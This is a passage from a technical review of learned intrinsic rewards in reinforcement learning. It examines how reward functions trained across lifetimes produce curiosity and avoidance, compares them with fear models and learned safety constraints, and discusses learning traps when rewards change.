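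Empty Rooms gives good support to the weakest claim, that curious behaviour appeared. The outer loop measured only extrinsic return, yet it produced a reward that sent agents to unvisited places. It is less certain how widely this happens. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) points to evidence from neuroscience that learning to explore in this way depends on tasks whose structure recurs, on memory and on learning from reward. Empty Rooms provides all three in a very clean form.

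A stronger claim is that the reward network computes something like a visit count. The maps are consistent with this, and so is the finding that a network without the agent's history did badly. But the history also contains other useful information, such as whether the agent has found the goal. The reward network could also produce similar maps by encouraging a fixed tour of the rooms, since every episode starts on the same square.

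Random ABC provides somewhat better evidence, because its learned reward depends on where the agent has been. In the second episode, the reward encouraged the agent to visit C if it had already been to A, and A if it had already been to C. Still, remembering one visit to one of two objects is much simpler than keeping a count for every square in four rooms. A direct test would bring agents to the same square once, ten times and a hundred times by different routes and compare the rewards. If the network tracks something like a count, the reward should fall with each visit, whatever the route.

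Zheng and colleagues say only that curiosity emerged where it was effective for the training tasks. These experiments do not support the strongest claim, that the learned reward would drive exploration even if exploring had been useless in training, and the theory suggests the opposite. If the goal had been in the same corner in every training lifetime, the best reward would have led new agents straight to that corner.

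*Using adaptive intrinsic motivation in RL to model learning across development*, a 2024 workshop paper by Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues, describes an experiment in which an agent has 100 steps to choose among ten actions with unknown payouts. An ordinary learner, which starts afresh in each lifetime, determines half of the agent's policy. A network trained across lifetimes determines the other half, using only the record of past actions. The network influences the choice of action directly, so it isn't a learned reward in the strict sense, but its training has the same two loops, one within each lifetime and one across lifetimes.

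In one version, the first action always gave a reward of about 10 and the others about 0. After training, the network favoured the first action from the first step of a new lifetime. The agent earned 999.9 on average, close to the maximum. An agent with a hand-designed bonus for rarely tried actions earned 908.2, because it spent time trying the other actions. The outer loop had learned not to explore, which was correct for these tasks. The same network would favour the wrong action from the start if a different action became the best.

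In another version, the payouts of all ten actions changed from one lifetime to the next, so exploration was useful. The trained agent earned 87.7, compared with 72.9 for the hand-designed bonus and 59.9 for an agent that acted at random half the time. This result is less convincing because Sandbrink and colleagues fixed the hand-designed methods at the same deliberately high strength as the network instead of tuning them. They also report a standard error of 25.9 for the trained agent's score, which is far too large to fit the highly significant differences they claim.

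The third claim matters most for replacing bonuses. A count bonus encourages exploration wherever the agent can count states, even if exploring isn't useful. A learned reward does so only if exploration was useful in the training tasks, so the learned reward can replace the bonus only on tasks where exploration is useful for similar reasons.

### A bonus with a learned weight

A less ambitious approach keeps the hand-designed bonus and learns how much weight to give it in each state. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent on

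$$\bar r = r^{\text{extrinsic}} + \alpha\,\beta(s)\,I^{+}$$

where I⁺ is ICM's prediction error, rescaled within each batch of experience and set to zero where it is below average. The number α is fixed at 0.001. A small network outputs β(s), which must lie between 0.1 and 2. Its training raises the correlation between the weighted bonus and the extrinsic return that follows, so the weight should rise in states where surprise tends to come before success. A penalty keeps β(s) from moving too far from 1.

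Nguyen and Nguyen tested the method on five tasks from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with doors, keys and boxes, using five random seeds. They compared it with PPO without a bonus and PPO with ICM at five fixed weights from 0.1 to 2. They report strong or best results on four tasks, with faster early learning and less variation between seeds. The learned weight brought no clear gain in the fifth task, a large empty room. Nearly every attempt there had zero extrinsic return, so the bonus had nothing to correlate with and β(s) stayed close to its starting value.

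That failure is informative because the task resembles Empty Rooms. An agent that has never reached the goal can't learn the value of exploration from its own returns. Zheng's reward network could reward exploration from the first step because agents in earlier lifetimes had found goals.

It is unclear whether α applies only to the adaptive method. If it does, that method's bonus weight never exceeds 0.002, while the smallest fixed weight is 0.1, 50 times as much. Some of the advantage could then come from using a much smaller bonus. A fixed weight of 0.001 would be a useful control.

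In two of the tasks, most of the learned weights fell close to the minimum by the end of training. Nguyen and Nguyen interpret this as a shift from exploration to exploitation, but the training objective gives no direct reason for a general fall. Multiplying every weight by the same factor barely changes the correlation, and the penalty pulls the weights back towards 1. The fall may be a by-product of differences between states.

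The method learns part of the reward in the sense used here, because optimisation sets the parameters of β(s) using the extrinsic return. But it still relies on ICM to measure surprise, and the weighted bonus can never be negative, so it can't teach avoidance. It also can't reward a useful but unsurprising act, such as picking up a key for the thousandth time. The method has no outer loop to test whether agents trained with these weights do better. A state can get a high weight because success usually follows it, even if the bonus there contributes nothing to that success.

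### Stronger opponents on larger tasks

ICM has also become a weak baseline. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) tested it in a MiniGrid task where the agent crosses a chain of rooms to reach a goal. In the smallest version, PPO with ICM ended slightly below PPO alone. ICM clearly helped with three and four rooms, but it barely helped with six because it kept rewarding the agent for turning on the spot. With a hand-designed correction based on learning progress, the agent still solved the six-room task.

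The ranking of the bonuses also changes with the task. In *ARM-FM* (2025), ICM did better than random network distillation and a third bonus on MiniGrid tasks with a locked door. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), a newer hand-designed reward outperformed both ICM and random network distillation when agents played Craftax-Classic without a task reward. Craftax-Classic is a survival game in which the agent gathers food, makes tools and fights enemies. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes a bonus that faded in Montezuma's Revenge as the agent ran out of new places and rose again when it entered a new region after about 20 million steps. Such a bonus should interfere less with exploitation than the ones Zheng and colleagues used.

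A learned reward would also have to beat agents that explore without any bonus. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) changes the learning algorithm instead of the reward. In the full version of Craftax, with a billion training steps and five seeds, its agent had neither an intrinsic reward nor the usual bonus for keeping the policy random. It was competitive with PPO and random network distillation when they had these bonuses, and it outperformed PPO without them.

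## Testing whether avoidance is learned

Random ABC tests avoidance as well as curiosity, because one of its three objects, B, is never worth visiting. The outer loop uses only lifetime return, with no separate term for avoiding B, so if the learned reward discourages visits to B, it does so because those visits lowered earlier agents' returns.

### One lifetime, episode by episode

To show what the reward network learned, Zheng and colleagues use a lifetime in which object A gives a reward of 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. They add up the learned reward along a route to each object, for agents with different histories.

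| Episode | Objects tried so far | Object the learned reward favours | Learned reward for going to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A | Negative |
| 2 | A | C | Negative |
| 2 | C | A | Negative |
| 3 | A and C | A | Negative |

The reward thus leads the agent to try A and C and then settle on A, and it discourages visits to B throughout. Agents trained on this reward came close to the hand-written benchmark strategy on average across 30 random seeds.

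That average also reflects how well the agent avoids A after finding it worse than C, which the example doesn't show. A is worse in 62.5% of lifetimes, and an agent that always kept returning to it would earn nothing on average, so the learned reward must usually discourage returning to A when it proves bad. This is more impressive than the penalty for B, which is the same in every lifetime and which a designer could write in one line.

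The example shows the learned reward for each route, not how often agents took it. New agents act at random at first, so some probably reach B in their first few episodes. An agent trained on the extrinsic reward also loses 0.5 at B in this lifetime and can learn to stay away. The most informative measurement would therefore be the number of visits to B per lifetime in each group.

### Why B gets a penalty and A gets a trial

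A's reward can be as low as −1, while B's is never below −0.5. Ranking the objects by their worst outcome would therefore mean avoiding A most, and ranking them by their average would mean always choosing C and never trying A. The learned reward follows neither rule, because the benefit of trying an object depends on whether the result could change a later choice.

Nothing the agent learns about B can change its choice, so visiting B only loses reward, however long the lifetime. Visiting A loses less reward on average, and what the agent learns there can improve every later episode.

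The outer loop learns this from the results of more than half a million lifetimes, in which agents that tried A early tended to earn more reward later than agents that tried B.

### What the training lifetimes must contain

The outer loop can learn a penalty only if the bad outcome happens in some training lifetimes. If B had been missing from every training room, the reward for approaching B would depend only on how the network generalised from A and C.

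The outcome must also lower the extrinsic return. The outer loop would discourage visits to B even if B always gave zero, because reaching B ends the episode before the agent can reach C. But suppose a vase stands on the direct route to C, and the extrinsic reward doesn't count broken vases. Walking around the vase takes two extra steps, which lowers the value of C by about 2% at the outer loop's discount factor of 0.99, so the outer loop would favour a reward that leads agents through the vase.

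The reward function's inputs must also distinguish the bad outcome from harmless ones. B is recognisable in every lifetime, so the reward function can penalise it in all of them. If the environment reshuffled the objects' appearances for each lifetime, every new agent would have to visit the bad object to identify it. An indirect sign can be enough, though, as prediction errors were for the simulated bird that learned to avoid the dark room.

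### Rare and irreversible harm

Rare harm makes the first of these conditions expensive to meet. Suppose an event happens in one lifetime in 1,000. The probability of seeing it at least once in n lifetimes is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, so a 95% chance requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

or 2,995 lifetimes. As a rule of thumb, the number is three divided by the probability, so an event with a probability of one in a million needs about 3 million lifetimes.

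The reward network for Random ABC was trained on enough lifetimes for the 1-in-1,000 event to occur about 500 times. In Key-Box, where lifetimes are much longer, training covered about a billion steps. If every episode ran to its time limit, those steps made up only 2,048 lifetimes, which leaves a 13% chance that the event never occurred.

Even if the rare event occurs during training, its effect may be too small to learn from. If it reduces the agent's return by 10 when it happens, it lowers the average lifetime return by only 0.01. Lifetime returns in Random ABC have a standard deviation of about 12.5 even for an agent that always chooses the best object, because the objects' values vary. An outer loop that compared only the average returns of two rewards would need more than 12 million lifetimes with each before a difference of 0.01 reached twice its standard error. The lifetime value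 function reduces this noise, because it can predict much of the variation from what the agent has already found, but a rare harm must still be very large to be detected.

An agent that learns from its own experience can't use what it learns from irreversible harm. A reward function learned across lifetimes can help later agents avoid that harm, but it must penalise them for approaching it, because a penalty given when the harm occurs comes too late.

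The score also counts an agent's destruction only as lost reward. Suppose that any negative value of A destroyed the agent in Random ABC. Trying A in the first episode would then destroy half of all agents, but the survivors would earn enough to bring the average lifetime return to 13.1, compared with 12.5 for always choosing C. The outer loop would therefore learn a reward that sends every new agent to A. To prevent this, the designer would have to subtract more than 1.25 from the score for each agent destroyed.

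### A model trained on past catastrophes

A more direct approach is to train a model to predict catastrophes and subtract its prediction from the agent's reward. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues developed this method for deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network instead of a table to estimate the return from each action.

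A DQN agent can repeat mistakes it had learned to avoid. Once it learns to avoid a catastrophe, catastrophes become rare in its training data, so the network gradually forgets them and the agent returns to dangerous behavior. A large fixed penalty doesn't solve this, because the network forgets the penalty too.

The method keeps two separate stores of past states. After each catastrophe, the last k states before it go into a danger store, and the earlier states of that episode go into a safe store. A second network, F, trains on equal numbers of states from both stores and estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within k steps. Since the danger store keeps old examples, F continues to train on catastrophes from long ago. The DQN then moves its estimate for each action towards

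$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated return from taking action a′ there. The fear factor λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the number k is called the fear radius. With λ = 40, a state with an estimated 10% chance of catastrophe costs the agent 4.

Lipton and colleagues designed a small game, Adventure Seeker, in which a player earns a reward of up to 1 per step for standing high on a hill but falls off if it goes too far. An ordinary DQN quickly learned to turn back in time, but after further training it always moved towards the edge. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs.

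The fear radius mattered in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps, while others had many catastrophes. In the bad runs, F gave a warning only in the last five steps, too late for the agent to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20.

Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. Agents with intrinsic fear scored higher in all three, and in Asteroids they also died less often. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. But in Seaquest, the agents with intrinsic fear died about as often as the others, so their higher scores aren't evidence of avoidance. They suggest that, for these agents, the extra points may have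 been worth the lost lives.

The penalty can also make the agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss when rewards are between 0 and 1. If the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, the best policy under the penalty earns at most λε less reward per step on average. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 2, which is no guarantee because the reward per step never exceeds 1. The guarantee is weakest where good performance requires staying close to danger, as it may in Adventure Seeker, where the reward is highest near the edge.

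Intrinsic fear is only partly a learned reward. Like ICM's forward model, F is trained only to predict. The designer still decides what counts as a catastrophe and chooses the radius and the fear factor. The learned part extends a penalty from the catastrophe to the states that lead up to it.

### Examples instead of deaths

Intrinsic fear requires catastrophes to learn from, which is a serious drawback for a robot that can break. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a fear model on recorded examples. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world called Sidewalk, where walking into danger ends the episode without a penalty from the environment. The training set contained 38 short sequences that approach the danger and 38 that don't.

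The fear model compares the agent's last few images with these examples. If the images' similarity to a dangerous sequence passes a threshold, the agent receives a negative reward. An older version compares single images. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes, with at most 150 steps per episode.

| Training | Episode length in steps | Fear reward per episode | Task reward per episode |
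|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 60.8 | −29.6 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | −6.2 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | −3.6 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | −9.5 | 0.001 |

With the two lower thresholds, agents survived somewhat longer than without fear. But they earned almost no reward, while an earlier method that started from a known optimal policy earned 0.769. Long episodes are therefore weak evidence of useful avoidance here, since an agent can reach the time limit by wandering in a safe place. The table shows only that the agent occasionally reached the goal, although Sanchez and colleagues describe it as able to solve such environments.

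Fear of single images made the agents die sooner because it gave them a negative reward at every step, averaging about −0.49, wherever they were. As in the maze with the pit, ending the episode early was the best way to limit the total penalty. A learned penalty must be smaller in safe states than in dangerous ones, or it teaches agents to seek danger.

### Costs learned from safe behaviour

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning often represent danger as a cost separate from the reward, then look for the policy with the highest return among those whose total expected cost stays below a limit. Recently, researchers have tried to learn the cost as well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers the cost function and the limit from preferences. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings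 with unknown constraints*, use demonstrations that show the agent the rewards but not the costs. Their method values each action by its expected reward and the apparent safety of the state, to keep the agent from being reckless or too conservative.

Demonstrations can teach avoidance without any catastrophes. If an expert repeatedly passes up a shorter route, the learner can infer that something is wrong with it. But *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the learner infers something different from what the expert was trying to avoid.

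Suppose a car at full speed needs 20 metres to stop and can't turn in time. If it's 10 metres from a tree, a crash is already inevitable. Careful drivers never get into that position or hit the tree, so their demonstrations can't distinguish the two. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a constraint learned from such demonstrations covers every state from which failure is inevitable. They tested this with about 200 demonstrations from simulated vehicles driving around a circular obstacle. The learned constraint roughly matched the inevitable-failure region they had computed separately, which was larger for a less agile vehicle.

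A constraint learned from a clumsy vehicle is therefore too cautious for an agile one, which could still brake or turn. A constraint learned from a vehicle that can stop at once covers only the obstacle, and a clumsier vehicle can plan around that. This qualifies the finding that the learned reward in Random ABC still worked when the agent's actions changed. Reaching B is bad for any agent, but how close an agent can safely come to a tree depends on its brakes. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from vehicles with different abilities and keeping only the states that all of them avoid, but they leave this for future work.

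The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) requires that its learned safety function never label an unsafe state as safe, but allows it to label safe states as unsafe. This makes sense when unsafe states are irreversible, as the paper assumes. In Random ABC, the same rule would forbid visits to A and lower the average lifetime return from 19.25 to 12.5.

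*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that an agent that starts with no knowledge of rewards or safety can't certify any state as safe, so nothing constrains its first action. The paper assumes that safety changes only gradually from one state to the next, so a measurement in one place gives information about its surroundings. That assumption fits a slope better than Random ABC, where B can be next to an empty square. A reward learned across lifetimes could supply the missing prior knowledge, but agents would need to use it to choose their first action, not just to update their policies afterwards.

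### Threats that are out of sight

Even a well-placed penalty can train the wrong behavior if it depends on seeing the threat. Byrnes gives the example of a reward function that penalizes an agent whenever a large spider is in view. At first, the agent may also avoid places where it has reason to expect a spider, because they resemble situations that brought a penalty. But if no penalty follows there, it learns to tell them apart and stops avoiding those places. It can even learn to look away from the spider. If each step with the spider in view brings a penalty of 1 and leaving the room takes five steps, an agent that watches the spider on its way out receives a total penalty of 5, while one that turns its back at once receives only 1.

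Byrnes argues that generalisation must therefore happen before the reward signal as well as after it. A learned detector could recognise that a spider is probably nearby and trigger a real penalty even when none is visible. Turning away would then not stop the penalty, so the agent would have a lasting reason to leave. Byrnes thinks the human brain works this way, because genes can build a detector for the sight of a spider but not for every kind of evidence that one is near.

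The detector must not unlearn the connection. It would make the same mistake as the agent if it trained on every moment without a visible spider as an example of safety. In his account of human social instincts, Byrnes suggests that the brain updates its detector of other people only when people are present, but keeps using it when they aren't. Lipton's fear model also generalises before the reward signal, because it can penalise a state in which nothing bad has happened yet. But it learns only from what happens within the fear radius, so the early signs of a threat that strikes later are labelled as safe.

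*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* presents a more optimistic view of generalisation, arguing that a learned reward model will naturally assign similar rewards to situations with similar internal representations, such as the agent's own pain and another agent's. Byrnes doesn't deny that this happens at first, but he expects further learning to remove it when the predicted reward fails to arrive. The two positions therefore differ partly on whether the reward model keeps learning and what it learns from.

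In Zheng's experiments, the reward network stays fixed while a new agent learns, so the agent's experience can't erase a penalty for an inferred threat. Outer-loop training could have removed the penalty earlier, but only if the penalty didn't help agents earn more reward. If bites from hidden spiders lowered agents' returns, a reward network with memory could learn to maintain the penalty after a spider left view. Random ABC can't test this, because its harmful object, B, is never hidden. A suitable test would let the agent see a harmful object move behind a wall, then compare the learned reward for walking behind that wall with the reward for walking behind an identical wall with nothing behind it.

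## What happens when the environment's rewards change

In Random ABC, each object keeps its value for a whole lifetime, so an agent that has learned to avoid an object never needs to go back to it. Zheng and colleagues also built Non-stationary ABC, in which two of the values change during a lifetime. One of A and C gives a reward of 1 and the other −1, and they swap values every 250 episodes, or three times in a 1,000-episode lifetime. B always gives −0.5.

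Agents with the learned reward recovered quickly after a swap, while agents trained on the extrinsic reward, with or without a count bonus, took longer. The paper shows one swap in detail, at episode 500. A few episodes before it, the learned reward for the agent's current behaviour turned negative and the entropy of its policy rose, meaning that the policy spread its choices more evenly. By the time of the swap, the agent was already less committed to the object that would become the worst in the room.

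### Why it helps to hedge before a swap

A policy gradient agent that is almost certain of its choice changes slowly. Suppose an agent chooses only between A and C and takes A with probability σ(θ), the function from the earlier two-action example. A has just dropped to −1 and C has risen to 1. If the agent trains on the extrinsic reward with exact updates and a step size of 1, each update lowers θ by

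$$2\,\sigma(\theta)\,\big(1-\sigma(\theta)\big)$$

The first update is 0.02 for an agent that takes A 99% of the time and 0.32 for one that takes A 80% of the time. The 99% agent needs 56 updates before it prefers C, while the 80% agent needs four.

With one update per episode, the slower switch reduces extrinsic reward by about 100. Hedging also reduces reward, because an agent that takes A only 80% of the time before the swap earns 0.60 per episode instead of 0.98. Hedging over all 250 episodes would lose 95, almost the whole benefit, while hedging over only the last ten loses 3.8. Hedging therefore helps an agent much more when it is well timed, and here the timing came from the learned reward.

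Part of the agents' flexibility came from a small incentive for randomness that the researchers added to every policy update and set five times as high in Non-stationary ABC as in their other worlds. The size of this incentive doesn't change during a lifetime, so it can't explain why entropy rose just before the swap.

### Knowledge of a schedule

The rewards swapped at the same three points in every training lifetime. The reward network's memory spans episodes, so it could learn to count episodes and anticipate the swaps. Zheng and colleagues accurately describe the result as capturing a regularly repeated change, but it doesn't show that the learned reward prepares agents for change in general.

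The paper reports no tests in which the swap comes at a different time, so we can only reason about what would happen. Suppose A drops to −1 after episode 100. By then the agent is fully committed to A and will be slow to leave it. The network might still respond sensibly, because in training a reward of −1 from A always meant that C was worth 1. But if the network relies mostly on its count, it could keep encouraging visits to A until about episode 250.

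If the swap comes late, the agent will start to hedge around episode 250 for no benefit. A network that responds to the extrinsic reward would soon lead the agent back to A, after a few poor episodes. One that relies on its count would send the agent to C and keep it there, where it would earn 2 less per episode than at A. If no swap ever comes, the agent could incur this loss three times in a lifetime. Moving the swap while keeping the trained reward network would easily show which signal the network uses.

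Sandbrink and colleagues ran a related test on their ten-action agent in which each action's payout had a fixed chance of changing at every step. The network trained across lifetimes also received the rewards in this version. Training used chances of up to one third and above two thirds. When payouts changed with a 10% chance, the trained agent beat both hand-designed methods, an agent that acted at random half the time and one that received a bonus for rarely tried actions. At 20%, it still beat the first but did no better than the second.

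At 50%, a rate not used in training, the order reversed, and the trained agent beat the bonus but clearly lost to the half-random agent. Sandbrink and colleagues present these results as evidence that their agent adapts better to volatility, but the evidence is mixed even within the trained range. The 50% case is also unusual because a payout lasts only two steps on average, so the agent has little time to use what it learns.

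### Changes that leave the goal alone

The learned reward from Random ABC worked much better when the agent changed than when the objects' values changed. It could still train agents with reversed controls, four extra diagonal moves, or Q-learning as their algorithm.

Zheng and colleagues explain this by distinguishing knowledge of what to do from knowledge of how to do it. A transferred policy might contain the rule "press up to reach A", which takes the agent away from A if up and down are swapped. The learned reward contains no rules about buttons. RL² and MAML both did poorly with reversed controls. The researchers couldn't apply either method's transferred policy at all when the agent had extra actions or a different learning algorithm.

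These tests changed how an agent reaches an object but not which objects are worth reaching. B was bad in all of them, so it helped that the learned reward steered the agent away from B. If B becomes good, the same reward steers the agent away from an object it should seek, however well that reward transfers.

### When B becomes the best object

Suppose that B's reward rises to 0.8 partway through a lifetime in Random ABC and nothing else changes. B is now always better than C, and better than A in nine lifetimes out of ten. An agent that knew all three values would earn on average

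$$0.9 \times 0.8 + \int_{0.8}^{1}\frac{a}{2}\,da = 0.72 + 0.09 = 0.81$$

per episode. An agent that keeps to the better of A and C earns 0.396, so finding out about B is worth 0.414 per episode.

The agent can only find out by going there. If B hasn't changed, the visit yields −0.25 on average instead of 0.396, a loss of 0.646. Let p be the probability that B has already changed and n the number of episodes left. Ignoring discounting, one test visit is worthwhile if

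$$0.414\,n\,p > 0.646\,(1-p)$$

| Episodes left | Smallest p at which a test visit pays |
|---|---|
| 10 | 13.5% |
| 25 | 5.9% |
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.16% |

With 1,000 episodes left, visiting B once raises the expected return even if the chance that B has improved is only about 1 in 640. But training in ordinary Random ABC does not favor a reward function that encourages this visit, because B never improved in any training lifetime.

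An agent may still reach B by accident. Its policy learns only from the learned reward, so the extrinsic reward of 0.8 can affect its behaviour only through the reward network, which never received a positive reward from B in training. If the network keeps penalising B, the visit will not reduce the agent's avoidance. An agent trained on the sum of both rewards would learn from the 0.8 directly, so a few accidental visits could begin to correct its avoidance.

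Changes for the worse are easier to discover. If the agent has settled on A and A's value falls from 0.2 to −0.8, the next visit reveals the change. The network may still respond badly, because A's value never changed within a training lifetime.

### A change before the lifetime starts

B might instead be worth 0.8 from the first episode of a new agent's life. This case is different because new agents start with a random policy. If a new agent were equally likely to end each episode at any of the three objects, it would reach B at least once in its first five episodes with probability

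$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 0.87$$

The true figure is probably lower, because the learned reward starts to discourage visits to B straight away. Still, many agents would discover B's new value early.

The reward network then receives an unfamiliar input, a large positive reward from B. It might have learned to lead agents back to the best object they have tried, and they would then settle on B. Or it might have learned to compare A with C and penalise B regardless, which would keep agents away from B. Both rules lead to the same choices in every training lifetime because B was never better than C, so training does little to favour one over the other. Zheng and colleagues don't report a test that would distinguish them. Such a test would only require training new agents in a room where B is worth 0.8 and checking whether the learned reward for going to B turns positive after the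 first visit.

If the reward network responds wrongly to B's new value, more exploration would not help the agent. When the value changes mid-lifetime, the problem is a lack of exploration, because even a network that would respond correctly is useless if the agent never visits B.

### Avoidance that prevents its own correction

People and organisations have a similar problem, which Denrell and March (2001) call the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Learners repeat what has gone well, so they drop options that at first seem worse than they are and never get the experience that would correct the mistake. This biases them against risky and new options, even if they don't dislike risk.

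A small example shows how the bias arises. An option gives 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true average is 0. Each learner tries it once. Those who receive −1 never return, so their estimate stays at −1. Those who receive 1 try it three more times, which brings their average estimate down to 0.25. The mean estimate across both groups is −0.375, which is too low because only the learners who first received 1 try the option again and correct most of their error.

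Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even if learners only reduce their use of an option that seems inferior. If the unlucky learners in the example return once instead of never, their average estimate rises to −0.5 and the overall mean to −0.125, which is much better but still too low. Denrell also shows that most learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule underestimate an option's expected value.

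A learned reward could reduce the ordinary hot stove effect. If A's reward varied from visit to visit during training, the outer loop would measure how much agents lose by giving up after one bad visit, and it could learn to encourage a second visit. Agents' avoidance of B comes instead from earlier lifetimes, in all of which it was correct.

The closest parallel in nature is probably an evolutionary trap, in which an animal's responses no longer suit surroundings that people have rapidly altered. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* reviews why animals may struggle to learn to stop avoiding things that would now benefit them or approaching things that now harm them.

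### Learning traps in people

*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) uses the term learning trap for a stable false belief that survives even extensive experience. It studies traps that arise when people attend to too few features of a situation. *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapts the earlier paper's task to test what happens when the rewards change.

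Participants played beekeepers and decided whether to approach or avoid cartoon bees. They earned one point for approaching a friendly bee, lost three points for approaching a dangerous one, and got nothing for avoiding a bee. Dangerous bees had a particular combination of two features, such as two legs and single wings. In each block of 16 bees, 12 were friendly. Someone who used both features could earn 12 points per block, while someone who avoided every bee with two legs earned only 8.

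After four blocks, the rule changed without warning, so that bees with two legs and double wings might become the dangerous ones. Participants who had been avoiding all two-legged bees had no way to notice, because the bees they approached were still all friendly and they still earned 8 points per block.

In the group that received feedback only on bees they approached, 21 people had not learned the full rule when it changed. Nineteen of them kept their old rule for the remaining six blocks, and none reported noticing a change. Among those in this group who had learned the full rule beforehand, 69% noticed. In a second group, which received feedback on every bee, including those they avoided, more than 60% eventually learned the new rule.

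Lee and colleagues then warned 102 new participants that the bees' behaviour might change once. The warning greatly helped those who had learned the full rule. Of those who avoided the relevant bees, 93% still ended up using a one-feature rule, and only one person noticed the change. An agent's designer should therefore make sure that a general signal of possible change also leads the agent to try what it avoids.

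Early losses make such traps more likely. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) changed the order in which people first encountered the bees. The table shows how many people used a one-feature rule in a final test.

| Feedback | Order of the first bees | Used a one-feature rule |
|---|---|---|
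| On every bee | Random | 5.3% |
| Only on approached bees | Random | 21.3% |
| Only on approached bees | Dangerous bees before some kinds of friendly bee | 42.7% |
| Only on approached bees | All kinds of friendly bee before the dangerous ones | 28.9% |

Missing feedback about avoided bees made the trap four times as common, and an unlucky order doubled its frequency again. Liu and Newell's group designed an order to prevent the trap, but it did no better than a random order.

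The comparison with agents is limited because these people formed their false beliefs during the task, whereas a new agent in Random ABC begins with a reward function that already penalises B. But missing feedback plays the same role in both cases. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, make the same point about artificial agents that keep learning after deployment. An agent's current policy determines what it experiences, so a failure to explore also limits the evidence it can use to adapt later.

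### Training on varied changes

The most direct remedy is to include changes in the training lifetimes. *TIMRL* (2025) trained simulated running robots on tasks in which the goal, such as the direction or speed of running, could change at any time step. An agent can't memorise a schedule of such changes, so it has to recognise each one from its effects. TIMRL is a method for learning policies across tasks, but the same kind of training could apply to a reward function.

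The training lifetimes must also be long enough for testing to be worthwhile. Suppose B improves to 0.8 at a random moment in a fraction q of lifetimes, and an agent tests B once, halfway through. With 1,000 episodes per lifetime, the test is worthwhile if q is above about 0.6%. With 50 episodes, as in Random ABC, q must be above about 12%. If a designer trained on 50-episode lifetimes and gave B a 1% chance of improving, the best reward for those lifetimes would discourage the test, even though agents with 1,000-episode lifetimes would benefit from it.

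Varied training also prepares agents only for the kinds of change it contains. If only B changes in training, the network may learn to recheck only B. Making every object unreliable during training avoids this, but agents would then spend time rechecking objects that never change.

### A minimum of exploration

A designer can instead require the agent to try every object occasionally. Suppose there is a 10% chance that B improves to 0.8 at a random moment in 1,000 episodes. An agent that never tests B loses about 20.7 on average. An agent that visits B every 200 episodes until it finds a change loses about 2.5 from wasted visits and about 4.1 from discovering the change late. The total of 6.6 is less than a third of the loss without tests.

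The agent should test B by making planned trips there. If it instead relies on making a random move 5% of the time, and B lies four squares in a straight line from its usual route, the chance of four random moves in a row toward B is about 1 in 40 million. The designer must also prevent the learned reward from controlling these trips, since it would train the agent to stop making them.

*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022) reports that young children explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap and learned its true structure better, though exploring could also lead to greater losses. Denrell and March found a similar trade-off, in which slower or less precise learning protects against rejecting good options too early but makes people and organisations persist longer with bad ones. In a room where B destroys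 the agent, even one test visit to B would be a mistake.

### Continuing to update the reward

If the outer loop kept running while a new agent learned, it could correct a network that responds wrongly to B's new value. But if the agent never visited B, the outer loop would have no information about that value and so could not correct the avoidance.

Even with visits, correcting the reward could be slow. If each trip takes four steps, 1,000 episodes allow about 200 updates of the reward network, each based on one lifetime, whereas the original training used 200,000 updates, each based on 64 lifetimes. LIRPG updates its reward as the agent learns, but its Atari runs lasted 50 million steps.

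Meinert and colleagues describe two further difficulties for any network that keeps learning. One is the kind of forgetting that led Lipton's DQN agents back into danger. The other is loss of plasticity, in which long training reduces a network's ability to learn. The group lists ten properties that an agent should have to keep learning throughout its life, and knows of no published test in which one agent had all ten.

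A simpler safeguard, suggested by the design of Sandbrink's agent, is to let a learner that uses only the extrinsic reward control part of the policy. How fast that learner updates matters a great deal. If it averages all its past rewards, then after 100 visits that each gave −0.5, a reward of 0.8 raises its estimate by only 0.013. For tasks with changing payouts, Sandbrink and colleagues instead moved the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward, which would raise it by 0.13 in this example.

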